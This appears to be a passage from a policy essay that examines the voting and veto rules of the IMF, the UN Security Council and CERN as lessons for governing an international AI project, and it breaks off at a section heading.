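Ethiopia's quota of 300.7 million SDRs gives it 3,007 votes, and basic votes bring its total to 4,459. That is 0.09% of all votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026). The Pacific state of Tuvalu has the smallest quota, 2.5 million SDRs, which gives it 25 votes. Basic votes bring its total to nearly 1,480, or about 0.03%. The American quota is about 33,000 times as large as Tuvalu's, but the United States has only about 560 times as many votes. Basic votes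 help the smallest members more than they hurt the large ones, because together they make up only about 5.5% of all votes.

In 2008 the members agreed on a formula for calculating what each country's share of the quotas should be:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's share of the world total. GDP is a weighted average of output at market exchange rates (60%) and output adjusted for price differences (40%). Openness measures a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, which is a rough guide to how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent of 0.95 narrows the gap between large and small countries, raising the result for a country with 0.1% of the weighted total by about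 30% relative to a country with 20%. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The formula is only a guide, and governments negotiate the actual quotas. In 2010 the formula gave China a 7.9% share, but the members agreed on 6.4%. By 2023 the same formula would have given China 14.4%, according to documents obtained by Kyodo News, while its actual share was still 6.4%.

The table uses figures that the IMF (2010) published to show how its reforms would change each member's share of the votes.

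| Member | Before 2006 | After the 2008 reform | After the 2010 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.02% | 16.73% | 16.48% |
| Japan | 6.11% | 6.23% | 6.14% |
| China | 2.93% | 3.81% | 6.07% |
| Germany | 5.97% | 5.80% | 5.31% |
| United Kingdom | 4.93% | 4.29% | 4.02% |

Members have not agreed to redistribute shares since then, so the last column is still very close to the current ones. The American share was 16.49% in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

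### Why the United States can block a decision alone

The IMF can approve a loan with a simple majority of the votes cast. Some financial decisions, such as the interest it charges borrowers, need 70% of all votes. The most important ones, including changes to quotas, need 85%. An amendment to the IMF's founding treaty needs the consent of three-fifths of the members, who must also hold 85% of the votes.

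If every member except the United States votes for a proposal, it gets 83.51%, 1.49 points short of the 85% threshold. Blocking such a decision takes just over 15% of the votes, and no other country has that many. Japan and China together have about 12%, but could block a decision with Germany. At the 70% threshold, the United States needs allies too. It could block a decision with Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, since together they have about 32%.

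Even at the IMF's lowest voting threshold, the United States cannot pass a decision alone. It would need another 33.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Under Forethought's plan, it would hold 52% of the votes and could win every ordinary vote alone.

The United States has kept its veto although its share of the votes has fallen. The original treaty required 80% of the votes for an amendment. By the 1970s the American share was close to 20%, and an amendment that took effect in 1978 raised the threshold to 85%. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the decline as a choice that made room for new members and reduced the American financial commitment while protecting the veto.

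### How the founders chose the weights

Delegates from 44 countries agreed to create the IMF at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The Americans had worked out the voting weights more than a year earlier. The economist Raymond Mikesell, then at the US Treasury, later described how his superior, Harry Dexter White, asked him for a formula based on national income, trade and reserves. White let him decide how much each factor should count but told him what the results should be. The United States should get about $2.9 billion and Britain, with its colonies, about half as much. The Soviet Union should come just behind Britain, and China somewhat further back. President Roosevelt had approved this ranking of America's main wartime allies.

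Mikesell found a formula that roughly fitted. At the conference he explained the factors behind it to the delegates without revealing the formula, and he thought they understood that the process was more political than scientific. The final quotas were $2.75 billion for the United States, $1.3 billion for Britain, $1.2 billion for the Soviet Union and $550 million for China. The French delegation objected to being placed below China.

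The weights had some basis, because only the United States could supply most of the dollars other countries wanted to borrow. But the formula made a political ranking look like a calculation. The founders of an AI monopoly could do the same if they chose whether to base votes on money, chips or population after learning which countries each option would favour.

Which government represents a country can matter as much as how the votes are weighted. The Chinese government that helped found the IMF lost the mainland in 1949 and moved to Taiwan, but it kept China's seat and votes until 1980, while the government in Beijing had no vote.

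### Why the weights have changed so slowly

According to the Congressional Research Service, China's share of world output at current exchange rates rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024. Its share of IMF votes nearly tripled, but only to about 6%. China has the largest gap of any member between its economic weight and its votes.

The 2010 reform narrowed the gap the most. It doubled total quotas, from about 238.5 billion SDRs to 477 billion, made China the third-largest member, and increased the shares of other emerging economies, including Brazil. The governors, usually finance ministers or central bank heads, approved it in December 2010, but key parts could take effect only after 113 members with 85% of the votes had accepted them. The United States had still not done so in March 2014 (Congressional Research Service, *IMF Reforms*, 2014). Other members had to wait until December 2015,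 five years after the governors' vote, for Congress to approve the reform, which took effect the next month. The American share fell by only a quarter of a percentage point, and the United States kept its veto.

In December 2023 the governors approved the next increase, a 50% rise in every member's quota under the 16th General Review of Quotas. This would give the IMF more permanent capital without redistributing votes. Japan had pressed for this arrangement because it feared that China would overtake it, The Japan Times (2023) reported. The United States said a redistribution would depend on China "respecting the roles and norms of the IMF", according to *IMFC Chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2023* (2023) by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for reform of the IMF and World Bank.

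Even this increase has stalled. Members were supposed to consent by November 2024, but the IMF has repeatedly extended the deadline, most recently to 15 November 2026. By late October 2025, 132 of the 191 members had consented. An American spending bill passed in March 2026 left out the increase, according to Lawder. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was still seeking congressional approval.

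Talks about redistribution have moved even more slowly. The IMF's executive board missed the governors' June 2025 deadline for developing possible approaches. In April 2026 it instead produced general principles, named after Diriyah in Saudi Arabia. The principles call for shares that better reflect the world economy, but also for avoiding "excessive change" to any member's share in a single review (IMF, 2026). Members disagree about whether the 2008 formula is still suitable and have agreed only to work on a new one.

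The 2010 reform raised China's quota share by 2.4 percentage points. If a review took effect every five years and each raised the share by the same amount, China would need four reviews, or about 20 years, to reach the 14.4% calculated for it under the IMF's formula in 2023. By then, its economy might have changed a great deal again.

Redistributing shares is hard because any increase for China or India reduces another member's share. Japan and several European countries would lose the most, and they vote on the decision. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect members to regard the next review, due in 2028, as illegitimate if it changes neither the formula nor the shares.

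### The borrowers' complaint and the creditors' reply

Poorer members object that the governments that set loan conditions rarely have to meet them. A government that needs an IMF loan may have to cut spending or raise taxes, while the members that hold most of the votes are usually lenders. Until late 2024, only two of the 24 executive directors, who run the IMF's daily business, represented some 45 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The IMF's members then added a 25th seat for the region. The G24 (2025), a group of developing countries that coordinates its positions on the IMF, wants quotas to follow members' relative economic positions more closely.

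But weighting votes more consistently by economic size would give China and India more votes and still leave many African countries with very few. Poor countries gain more from basic votes, which every member gets in equal number. These made up about 11% of all votes under the 1944 plan, but their share fell to about 2% because quotas kept growing and basic votes did not. The 2008 reform then tripled the number of basic votes. A founding promise of equal votes can therefore lose most of its value without anyone repealing it.

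Creditors reply that they will put large sums into the IMF only if they control how it lends. The long delays in Congress support this, since American legislators have been reluctant to approve money even with a US veto to protect it. One vote per country would let borrowers lend themselves the creditors' money, and the creditors would probably stop providing it.

This is a reason to give creditors a good deal of influence, but it doesn't justify the present shares. The United States provides 14.5% of the IMF's main pool of lending resources and has 16.49% of the votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that China has been willing to contribute more to parts of the international lenders where extra money brings few or no votes. Creditors may also want other things from an institution, such as stable export markets or a good reputation.

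The creditors' argument is weaker for an AI monopoly. If an IMF loan goes badly, the lenders may lose money, so it is reasonable to give them more say. If an AI monopoly loses control of its systems, people in countries that paid nothing could also be harmed. They have a claim to some protection regardless of how much their countries invested.

### Influence without a vote

The executive board usually decides by consensus, and Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance* (2020) reports that the board keeps formal votes to a minimum. The weights still matter because the chair can judge whether a proposal has enough support by adding up the votes behind the directors who favour it. Staff, knowing this, have little reason to propose anything the largest members will reject.

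Many countries also share a director, who must cast all of the group's votes together. In 2016 Armenia had 2,741 votes in a group that held 5.45% of the total and included Belgium, the Netherlands and Ukraine. Armenia could not vote separately if it disagreed with its director, but it could try to persuade a director who had far more votes than it did.

Large members also influence appointments. By custom the managing director has been a European and the first deputy an American. Several studies cited by the Congressional Research Service suggest that American allies tend to get loans on better terms. These advantages do not appear in the table of votes, so an AI project could publish fair voting shares and still give its host most of the influence through its staff. (Calculations of formal voting power, which a later section applies to an AI project, also leave out such influence.)

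Recent events suggest how much influence the United States has over the IMF. It left 66 international bodies in early 2026 but stayed in the IMF, and GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* connects that decision with American votes and veto power. In 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the IMF spent too much effort on climate change and gender. The IMF then cut back that work and appointed his former chief of staff as its second-highest official. It also lent $20 billion to Argentina at American urging. In April 2026 Bessent said, "I think we are very aligned now."

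The voting rules alone cannot explain these changes, because the United States could also threaten to leave or withhold money. The veto may have made that threat less necessary. GZERO Media asks whether the IMF can still criticise American policies as freely as those of other countries. If it cannot, borrowers have less reason to trust its advice, even though its rules have not changed.

### Where dissatisfied members went

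China has stayed in the IMF, but it has also created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), where it has more control. The AIIB opened in 2016 and lends for projects such as railways and power stations. It competes more directly with the World Bank than with the IMF. According to the Congressional Research Service, many observers think China created it partly because of frustration over votes in the older institutions.

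China holds 26.4% of the AIIB's votes. The bank's most important decisions need 75% of the votes and the support of two-thirds of its members, so China can block them by itself. China gave itself the same kind of veto that the United States has at the IMF. But the AIIB shares 12% of its votes equally among members, about twice the proportion at the IMF, which helps small countries a little.

The United States did not join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but Britain, Germany and other American allies did. In 2023 the bank's Canadian communications director resigned, saying the Chinese Communist Party dominated it, and Canada suspended its participation indefinitely.

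Asian governments have also looked for other sources of emergency loans. After Washington opposed a plan for an Asian monetary fund in 1997, Japan, China, South Korea and the countries of Southeast Asia arranged to lend one another foreign currency. They have never drawn on the arrangement, so it has not replaced the IMF in practice.

The world can have several development banks, and a borrower may benefit from the choice. But an AI monopoly would end if dissatisfied members built a second laboratory. If it had to suppress such laboratories, members would lose the easiest way to express dissatisfaction without leaving. Its founders would need to settle complaints about votes sooner than the IMF has.

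### Joining, acceptance and survival

Weighted votes probably made it easier for the largest economies to join, since the US Congress would hardly have funded a bank that its borrowers controlled. They did not persuade the Soviet Union, which signed the agreement at Bretton Woods but never ratified it. Its proposed quota was the third largest, but it would have had only about 12% of the votes, too few to block an amendment. A generous share may not satisfy a rival that expects the other members to vote against it. Baruch's plan met the same problem two years later.

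Many small states have joined, and membership has grown from 30 to 191. Many joined because they might need a loan and had few other places to get one, so their membership is little evidence of whether they think the voting shares are fair. They have mostly argued for changes from inside, and only a few members have ever left. Cuba left in 1964, and Indonesia left but rejoined within two years.

The IMF has lasted for eight decades partly because its strongest member has a reason to stay. It also has about 3,100 staff, far above the size at which Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations rarely die. But its distribution of votes no longer matches the economic facts that once justified it, so although the IMF has survived, it has lost some acceptance.

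Faster adjustment of voting shares could be worse for an AI monopoly. In Forethought's growth model, a bloc with 60% of world output could have about 86% after 15 years. If the monopoly recalculated votes to match output, that bloc would pass the 85% threshold for rewriting the founding terms and could do so alone. China objects to how slowly its IMF voting share rises as its economy grows, but in an AI monopoly slow changes could protect weaker members from a leader whose economy the monopoly had helped to grow.

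## Permanent seats and vetoes in the UN Security Council

IMF votes slowly follow economic size, but the UN Security Council reserves permanent seats and vetoes for five named countries: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council also resembles an AI monopoly more closely than the IMF does, because it claims the exclusive right to authorise force between states. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, states may use force against one another without the Council's permission only in self-defence.

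### The voting rule

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, with one vote for each of the 193 UN members. Article 27 of the Charter, reproduced in the UN's *Voting System*, gives each Council member one vote. Nine votes are enough for a procedural decision, such as adding an item to the agenda. Any other decision needs nine votes with no permanent member voting against, so France alone can defeat a resolution that the other fourteen members support. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but doesn't want to stop it can abstain.

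Each of the same five countries can block changes to the rule. A Charter amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly, which is 129 countries, and then ratification by two-thirds of all members, including the permanent five. Taking away France's veto would therefore require France's consent. The United States could in principle lose its IMF veto if its share of the votes fell to 15%, but a permanent member of the Security Council keeps its seat even if its wealth or power declines.

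### How the great powers wrote the Charter

In the late summer of 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted a plan for the UN at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. They agreed that their countries would have permanent seats and that France would eventually get one, but they did not agree on the veto. The Soviet Union wanted to be able to veto even decisions about its own disputes. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that the veto would cover matters of substance but not procedure, and that a party to a dispute would abstain when the Council voted on how to settle it peacefully.

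Fifty countries met in San Francisco that April to finish the Charter. Some delegates said the veto violated the equality of states, and some feared that naming permanent members would stop the UN from adapting as power shifted. Australia proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The committee in charge then accepted the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions.

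*Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes how US Senator Tom Connally addressed those who objected to the veto. He told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his own copy.

The great powers made arguments as well as threats. The League of Nations had suffered without the United States. Any member of the League's Council could block a decision, so a veto for only five countries was less restrictive. The five would also supply most of the troops and did not want other countries to commit those troops to a war. The US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, 25 years after rejecting the League.

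Even so, *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) argues that these particular five vetoes were avoidable. Roosevelt wanted Brazil as a sixth permanent member, but Britain and the Soviet Union objected. *The birth of the United Nations* (Global Governance Forum) also describes proposals to weight General Assembly votes by measures such as population, trade and defence spending. Governments rejected weighted voting for the Assembly but adopted it at the IMF.

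### Part agreement, part coalition

The great powers that agreed to the Charter were rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out of the IMF, where it would have had no veto, but joined the UN, where it could block almost anything. It had other reasons too, but a government that expects to be outvoted has good reason to prefer a veto to a large share of the votes.

The smaller states joined a coalition whose main terms the great powers had already settled, though they won some changes, including an explicit right of self-defence. E-International Relations' *UN Security Council* says that some accepted because they thought the arrangement served their interests, and others because they saw it as a fait accompli. Their alternative was probably no UN at all. A country that stayed out could not fully escape the Council, because the Charter says the UN will make non-members follow its principles as far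 as peace requires. An AI monopoly would also have to claim authority over outsiders.

Many of the people the Charter affected had no delegate at the San Francisco conference, where it was written. Only four African countries attended, because most of the continent was under colonial rule, and the founders excluded Germany and Japan as enemies. To join, countries that became independent later had to accept the Charter as it stood. Their joining shows that they preferred membership to isolation, but it does not show that they approved of the veto.

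### How the founding terms froze

To win over the objectors, the 1945 Charter included a promise that the General Assembly would consider holding a conference to review the Charter within about ten years. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time", but it has never done so. All five permanent members would still have to ratify any amendment the conference proposed.

The Council's membership rules have changed only once. By 1963 the UN had more than twice as many members as at its founding, mostly because of new states in Africa and Asia. In December of that year the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen and to raise the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. The change took effect on 31 August 1965, according to the UN's *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. China was the only permanent member to vote for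 the enlargement. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five ratified it within two years. The new states had enough influence to gain four elected seats, a change that took little power from the permanent members.

Two permanent seats have changed hands without an amendment to the UN Charter. The government in Beijing took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's in 1991. The Charter still lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics". Germany's economy has grown larger than Britain's or France's, and India has more people than any permanent member, but neither country has a permanent seat. Neither do any of Africa's 54 countries.

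The UN Charter's limits on the permanent members have lasted less well than its protections for them. One rule requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting. Council members obeyed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar cited by Security Council Report found 16 violations between 1952 and 1990, and members now almost never follow it. Some commentators think Russia should have to abstain on certain drafts about its war in Ukraine, but nobody can make it do so. A founding clause can therefore remain in a treaty after the strongest members have stopped obeying it.

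### Reform since the 2024 Pact for the Future

In the Pact for the Future, a UN declaration adopted in September 2024, world leaders promised to intensify efforts to agree on the future of the veto, including possible limits on its use. They had agreed on no limits by July 2026, when the General Assembly postponed the negotiations to its next session. China welcomed the postponement, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026). India's ambassador complained that 17 rounds of talks had produced no concrete outcome, as Pandey (2026) reports in *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*.

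Reformers disagree with one another as well as with the permanent members:

- Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, want a Council of 25 or 26 members with six new permanent seats, two of them for Africa. New permanent members would have no veto at first, and the question would return after 15 years, according to Zerkalo.az's *Совет Безопасности после 1945 года* (2026), an Azerbaijani analysis.
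- The African group wants full permanent status, including the veto.
- A group called Uniting for Consensus, which includes Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea, wants more elected seats with longer terms and no new permanent ones. It has 12 members, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026).

Africa's 54 countries and the 12 in Uniting for Consensus total 66, and an amendment fails if 65 countries withhold their votes. The two groups could therefore stop the G4's plan even if all five permanent members supported it.

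Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he supported seats for India and Brazil but not for Germany or Japan, and that reform must not reduce the permanent members' rights. China's ambassador opposed setting deadlines or negotiating a written text before there is consensus, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). He also saw growing interest in rotating regional seats, which would leave the five permanent members' position intact.

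India's position has hardened. In October its ambassador said that new permanent members without a veto would be "second-class", according to ETV Bharat's *New UNSC Permanent Members Without Veto Would Be 'Second-Class'* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the G4's offer to wait. If the six new members got vetoes, eleven countries could each block the Council, so reform could make it more representative but also deadlocked more often.

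### How often the permanent members use the veto

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026, not including two that members cast in private.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

Vetoes blocked ten draft resolutions in the 1990s, compared with 37 between 2015 and 2024. The seven blocked in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and the United States has mostly used its veto to protect Israel.

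On 17 September 2026, Russia and China cast another joint veto, blocking a US draft to extend the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 in favour, two against and two abstentions, according to Massoud (2026) in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*. The sanctions had returned in 2025 under a "snapback" clause that reversed the usual effect of the veto. Under the clause, they would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China say the arrangement expired in October 2025. The United States now plans its own panel with other countries, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

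On 30 October Russia alone vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that had 11 votes in favour. The UN mission there had monitored a ceasefire since 1991, and its mandate ran out on 31 October. Russia's own draft, which would simply have extended the mandate for a year, got three votes. The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* cites local reports that a small team started to close the mission on 1 November.

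A veto leads to whatever would happen if the Council did nothing. It ended the mission because the mission needed renewing, and under the snapback clause it would have kept the sanctions in place because they did not need renewing. The founders of an AI monopoly would also have to choose, for example, whether permission to train a more powerful model expires every year or lasts until members withdraw it. With yearly expiry, any country with a veto could stop the project. Otherwise, any country with a veto could keep the project running over everyone else's objections.

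Other countries can make a veto more embarrassing but cannot overturn it. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of each veto. Its president, Khalilur Rahman, said during the October debate on Iran that this "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The Assembly can also recommend action when the Council is deadlocked, but members need not comply. France and Mexico have proposed that the permanent members voluntarily stop using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. It has 107 supporters, but France is the only permanent member among them.

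Permanent members can also veto candidates for UN Secretary-General. Two of them again voted against the frontrunner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, in a poll at the end of November 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026).

### Where the Council's authority comes from

The Council has no army, and Binder and Heupel, who study how governments talk about it, note that it cannot enforce its decisions on its own. Governments still go to some trouble to get its approval, and two political scientists give different reasons why.

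In *After Anarchy* (2007), Ian Hurd argues that the Council has authority when governments believe they ought to obey it. Governments that believe this defer to it, and even cynical governments want its approval because others take that approval seriously.

One of Hurd's cases is Libya. In 1992 the Council banned flights to and from the country to make it hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya offered a trial in a neutral country and argued that the United States and Britain were misusing the Council. The ban remained legally in force, but fewer governments thought they should obey it, and in June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing it. Two months later the United States and Britain accepted a trial in the Netherlands.

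Erik Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, argues that governments and citizens look to the Council for political reassurance, not an independent judgement of right and wrong, so it can be useful without being fair. If the United States plans to attack another country, a small state may not know whether this is a limited operation or a sign that Washington will ignore all limits. If Russia, China and France accept the plan, it is less likely to start a wider conflict. If they refuse, other states have a shared warning and can coordinate their response.

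The two accounts have different implications, though neither author wrote them out in this form:

| | If authority rests on belief (Hurd) | If authority rests on great-power agreement (Voeten) |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful state bypasses the Council | It loses help from governments that think the Council should decide, and the Council weakens if others copy it | Others treat the act as riskier, but the Council keeps its value as a signal |
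| Vetoes cause a deadlock | If the vetoes look selfish, governments may also obey less when the Council does agree | Each government judges for itself until the five agree again |
| New permanent members join | Belief may grow if the change seems fair | The signal improves only if the new members' opposition would matter |

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits both Hurd's account and Voeten's. The United States and Britain could not get nine votes for a resolution authorising it, France threatened a veto, and they invaded anyway. Other countries had paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised, but the United States bore nearly all the cost in 2003. Other governments may have contributed less because they thought the war illegitimate, as Hurd's account suggests, or because they thought it dangerous, as Voeten's does. Two months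 after the invasion, the United States returned to the Council for a resolution on the occupation, so the Council had not become irrelevant.

NATO's bombing of Serbia during the Kosovo conflict in 1999 fits Voeten's account somewhat better. NATO did not ask the Council for authorisation because it expected a Russian veto. Two days after the bombing began, the Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian draft resolution condemning it. Agreement among NATO's members seems to have reassured many governments, though some may have thought the cause was just.

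A sharper test would be whether governments obey agreed resolutions less after a long run of vetoes. Unlike Voeten's account, Hurd's gives a reason to expect this. Complaints alone would not settle the question. Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, examined what governments said about the Council in General Assembly debates and found far more criticism than praise, mostly about its procedures. But governments also compete for its elected seats, and India, one of its harshest critics, is campaigning for one in 2028.

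The accounts can be partly combined. In *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law* (2013), Hurd himself describes the Council's power as a mixture of Charter law, beliefs about its legitimacy and the interests of powerful states. He has also questioned the common claim that a more representative Council would automatically be more legitimate.

Voeten's account suggests that joint American and Chinese approval of an AI monopoly would reassure other countries that the project was unlikely to start a war. That reassurance would give them little reason to report suspicious chip purchases on their own territory, and such reporting may depend on the belief Hurd describes.

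### Survival without acceptance

Judged only by its survival, the Council looks like a great success. It has operated for eight decades with the same five permanent seats. It also remains active, adopting 46 resolutions in 2024 although vetoes blocked seven other drafts, so it is not what Gray calls a zombie, an organisation that survives without doing much. It has become less effective mainly where a permanent member or its ally is at war, and less accepted among governments that see its membership as a relic of 1945.

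Defenders of the veto argue that some deadlocks are useful because they keep the UN from being drawn into a war against one of its own strongest members. No permanent member has left the UN, whereas Germany, Japan and Italy all left the League. This is a good reason to want the United States and China to have vetoes over an AI monopoly, if one of them would otherwise stay outside and race. But the Charter gave the Council a broader job than keeping great powers in the UN, which was to maintain peace for everyone.

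The founders' terms are hard to repair because the countries that benefit from them must approve any change. Dissatisfied states have left the Council in place but worked around it through the General Assembly, NATO or their own sanctions. An AI monopoly could likewise keep its original voting rules while members quietly stopped reporting violations.

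## Equal votes and income-scaled payments at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote, however much it pays. People who want governments to develop AI together often call for a "CERN for AI". Most of them mean an open research centre, but the founders of a monopoly could also copy CERN's voting rules.

### How the Council votes

According to CERN, nine governments signed its founding treaty in Paris on 1 July 1953, and three more signed later. The treaty took effect in September 1954. Under that treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, a Council of member governments sets policy. CERN now has 25 members.

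| Decision | Majority needed | Votes needed if all 25 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Most matters | More than half of the members voting | 13 |
| The annual budget | Two-thirds of the members voting | 17 |
| New programmes, the scale of payments, the choice of Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | 17 |
| New members, changes to the Convention | Every member | 25 |

Abstaining from a budget vote only reduces the number of votes counted. Abstaining on a new programme has the same effect as voting against it, because 17 members must vote in favour. On most questions about a programme, only participating states can vote.

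A member loses its vote if its debt to CERN exceeds its contributions for the current and previous years combined. At today's rates, Germany could fall about 500 million Swiss francs behind before losing its vote. Two-thirds of all members can restore the vote if the state missed its payments for reasons beyond its control. Under CERN's (2023) rules of procedure, the state must also promise to settle the debt within a reasonable time.

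### Who pays

Each state pays in proportion to its net national income, which is roughly what its residents earn in a year after allowing for wear on buildings and machines. The Convention requires the Council to set these shares every three years, using income over the latest three years with available figures, but in practice the Council approves new shares every year.

The calculation projects income forward to the year of payment. For the 2011 payments, CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) multiplied income in 2007 by −7/6, in 2008 by 2/6 and in 2009 by 11/6, and added the results. This is equivalent to fitting a straight line to the three years and extending it to 2011. German income had fallen in the 2009 recession, so the formula gave €1,765 billion, less than Germany had earned in any of the three years. A recession therefore lowers a country's bill sooner than it would under a plain average.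 The Council revised the arrangements in December 2025.

Under the original treaty, no state had to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme, according to the text printed in the Dutch government's treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, 1953). The present Convention has no fixed limit, but the Council can set a ceiling for each programme by a two-thirds vote. It can change that ceiling later only if no participating state votes against the change.

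The table uses the 2026 scale that CERN published.

| Member | Share of payments | Cost of its one vote (million Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44% | 251.9 |
| United Kingdom | 15.07% | 185.7 |
| France | 12.96% | 159.7 |
| Italy | 9.64% | 118.8 |
| Slovenia | 0.27% | 3.4 |
| Estonia | 0.17% | 2.1 |

Germany pays about 121 times as much as Estonia for the same vote. A defender of the system can say that they make an equal effort, since both pay a similar fraction of their income. But Estonia has about 1.4 million people and Germany about 84 million, so each Estonian has about 60 times as much weight in the Council as each German.

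The 13 smallest payers could form a simple majority while paying only 12.5% of the budget. The 17 smallest could reach two-thirds with 22.7%.

The equal vote is also limited to full members, and associate members pay without having a vote. India, an associate member, pays 18.9 million francs in 2026, more than 11 of the 25 full members do, though full membership would cost it far more.

### The second count, by money

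CERN's Finance Committee advises the Council on spending. Each member state has one vote on it, but under the committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2022), its main recommendations also need support from states that together pay a set share of contributions. For the accounts, the staff rules and the scale of payments, the states in favour must together pay at least 51% of all contributions. For the budget, the medium-term plan and major projects outside that plan, they must also pay at least 70% of the contributions of the states present, and abstentions count as votes against.

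No state can block a recommendation alone. If every state attends, Germany can block a budget recommendation with any one of Britain, France and Italy, since even Germany and Italy together pay 30.08%. The three largest payers together pay 48.5%, just too little to block a decision that needs only 51%.

The 17 smallest payers therefore could not get a budget through the Finance Committee, but they might still get it through the Council. If the committee refuses a proposal, the Council discusses it and sends it back. After a second refusal, the Council may vote anyway, with each state's vote counting equally. CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* notes that the Council is in principle free to ignore the committee but in practice had never contradicted it. A majority of small states has good reason to be cautious, because CERN would lose more than a third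 of its money if they forced a budget on Germany and Britain and those two left.

Equal votes still let small states block decisions. Nine members that together pay 5.8% of the budget can stop the Council from approving a new programme. So a major decision usually needs the consent of many states, including ones that jointly pay most of the budget.

CERN introduced the second count in stages. A December 1994 resolution required budget recommendations to have the support of states paying two-thirds of contributions. In 2002 the Council extended a 51% rule to most other financial matters, but only until it had finished building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC started up in 2008, and the 51% rule is still in force. In 2020 a working group on CERN's governance put voting in the Council first on its list of topics, according to CERN's *Mandat du Comité des finances* (2022).

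The ESRF in Grenoble, another European laboratory, which produces powerful X-rays for research, counts both shares and partners in its main voting rule. According to *TESLA Technical Design Report Part I*, a simple majority needs at least half of the shares and no more than half of the partners opposed.

### Why the founders chose equal votes

CERN's founders knew of other voting models, such as the IMF's weighted votes. Five of them had signed the 1951 treaty for the European Coal and Steel Community, which required an ordinary majority in the council of governments to include one of the largest producers.

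CERN's founders could probably do without weighted votes because no government paid enough to insist on a veto like the American one at the IMF. Britain and France were each to pay 23.84%, West Germany 17.70% and Italy 10.20%. If votes had been proportional to payments, those four countries would have held about 76% of them, leaving the other eight with little influence.

The founders also wanted poorer countries to join. Yugoslavia was due to pay 1.93% and Greece 0.97%. Eight other governments offered to cover about two-thirds of these sums until the end of 1956 so that both could be full members, each with a full vote.

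Equal votes gave West Germany and Italy the same say as the war's winners, which a formula for weighting votes might not have done. *Particle accelerators as a path to intergovernmental collaboration* (2026) notes that CERN's founders included France, which had been on the winning side, and Italy, which had been on the losing side. West Germany was still under Allied occupation when the physicist Werner Heisenberg signed for it, and it got the same vote as two of its occupiers. These reasons for equal votes are inferences from the terms, since governments can choose a rule for reasons they do not write into it.

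Before the large payers accepted equal votes under the treaty, they had more influence than the small ones over whether it took effect. It needed ratification by at least seven states, including Switzerland as host, that together accounted for at least 75% of payments. If Britain had stayed out, every other founder except Greece would have had to ratify. If Britain and France had both stayed out, CERN could not have opened.

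### What made equal votes bearable

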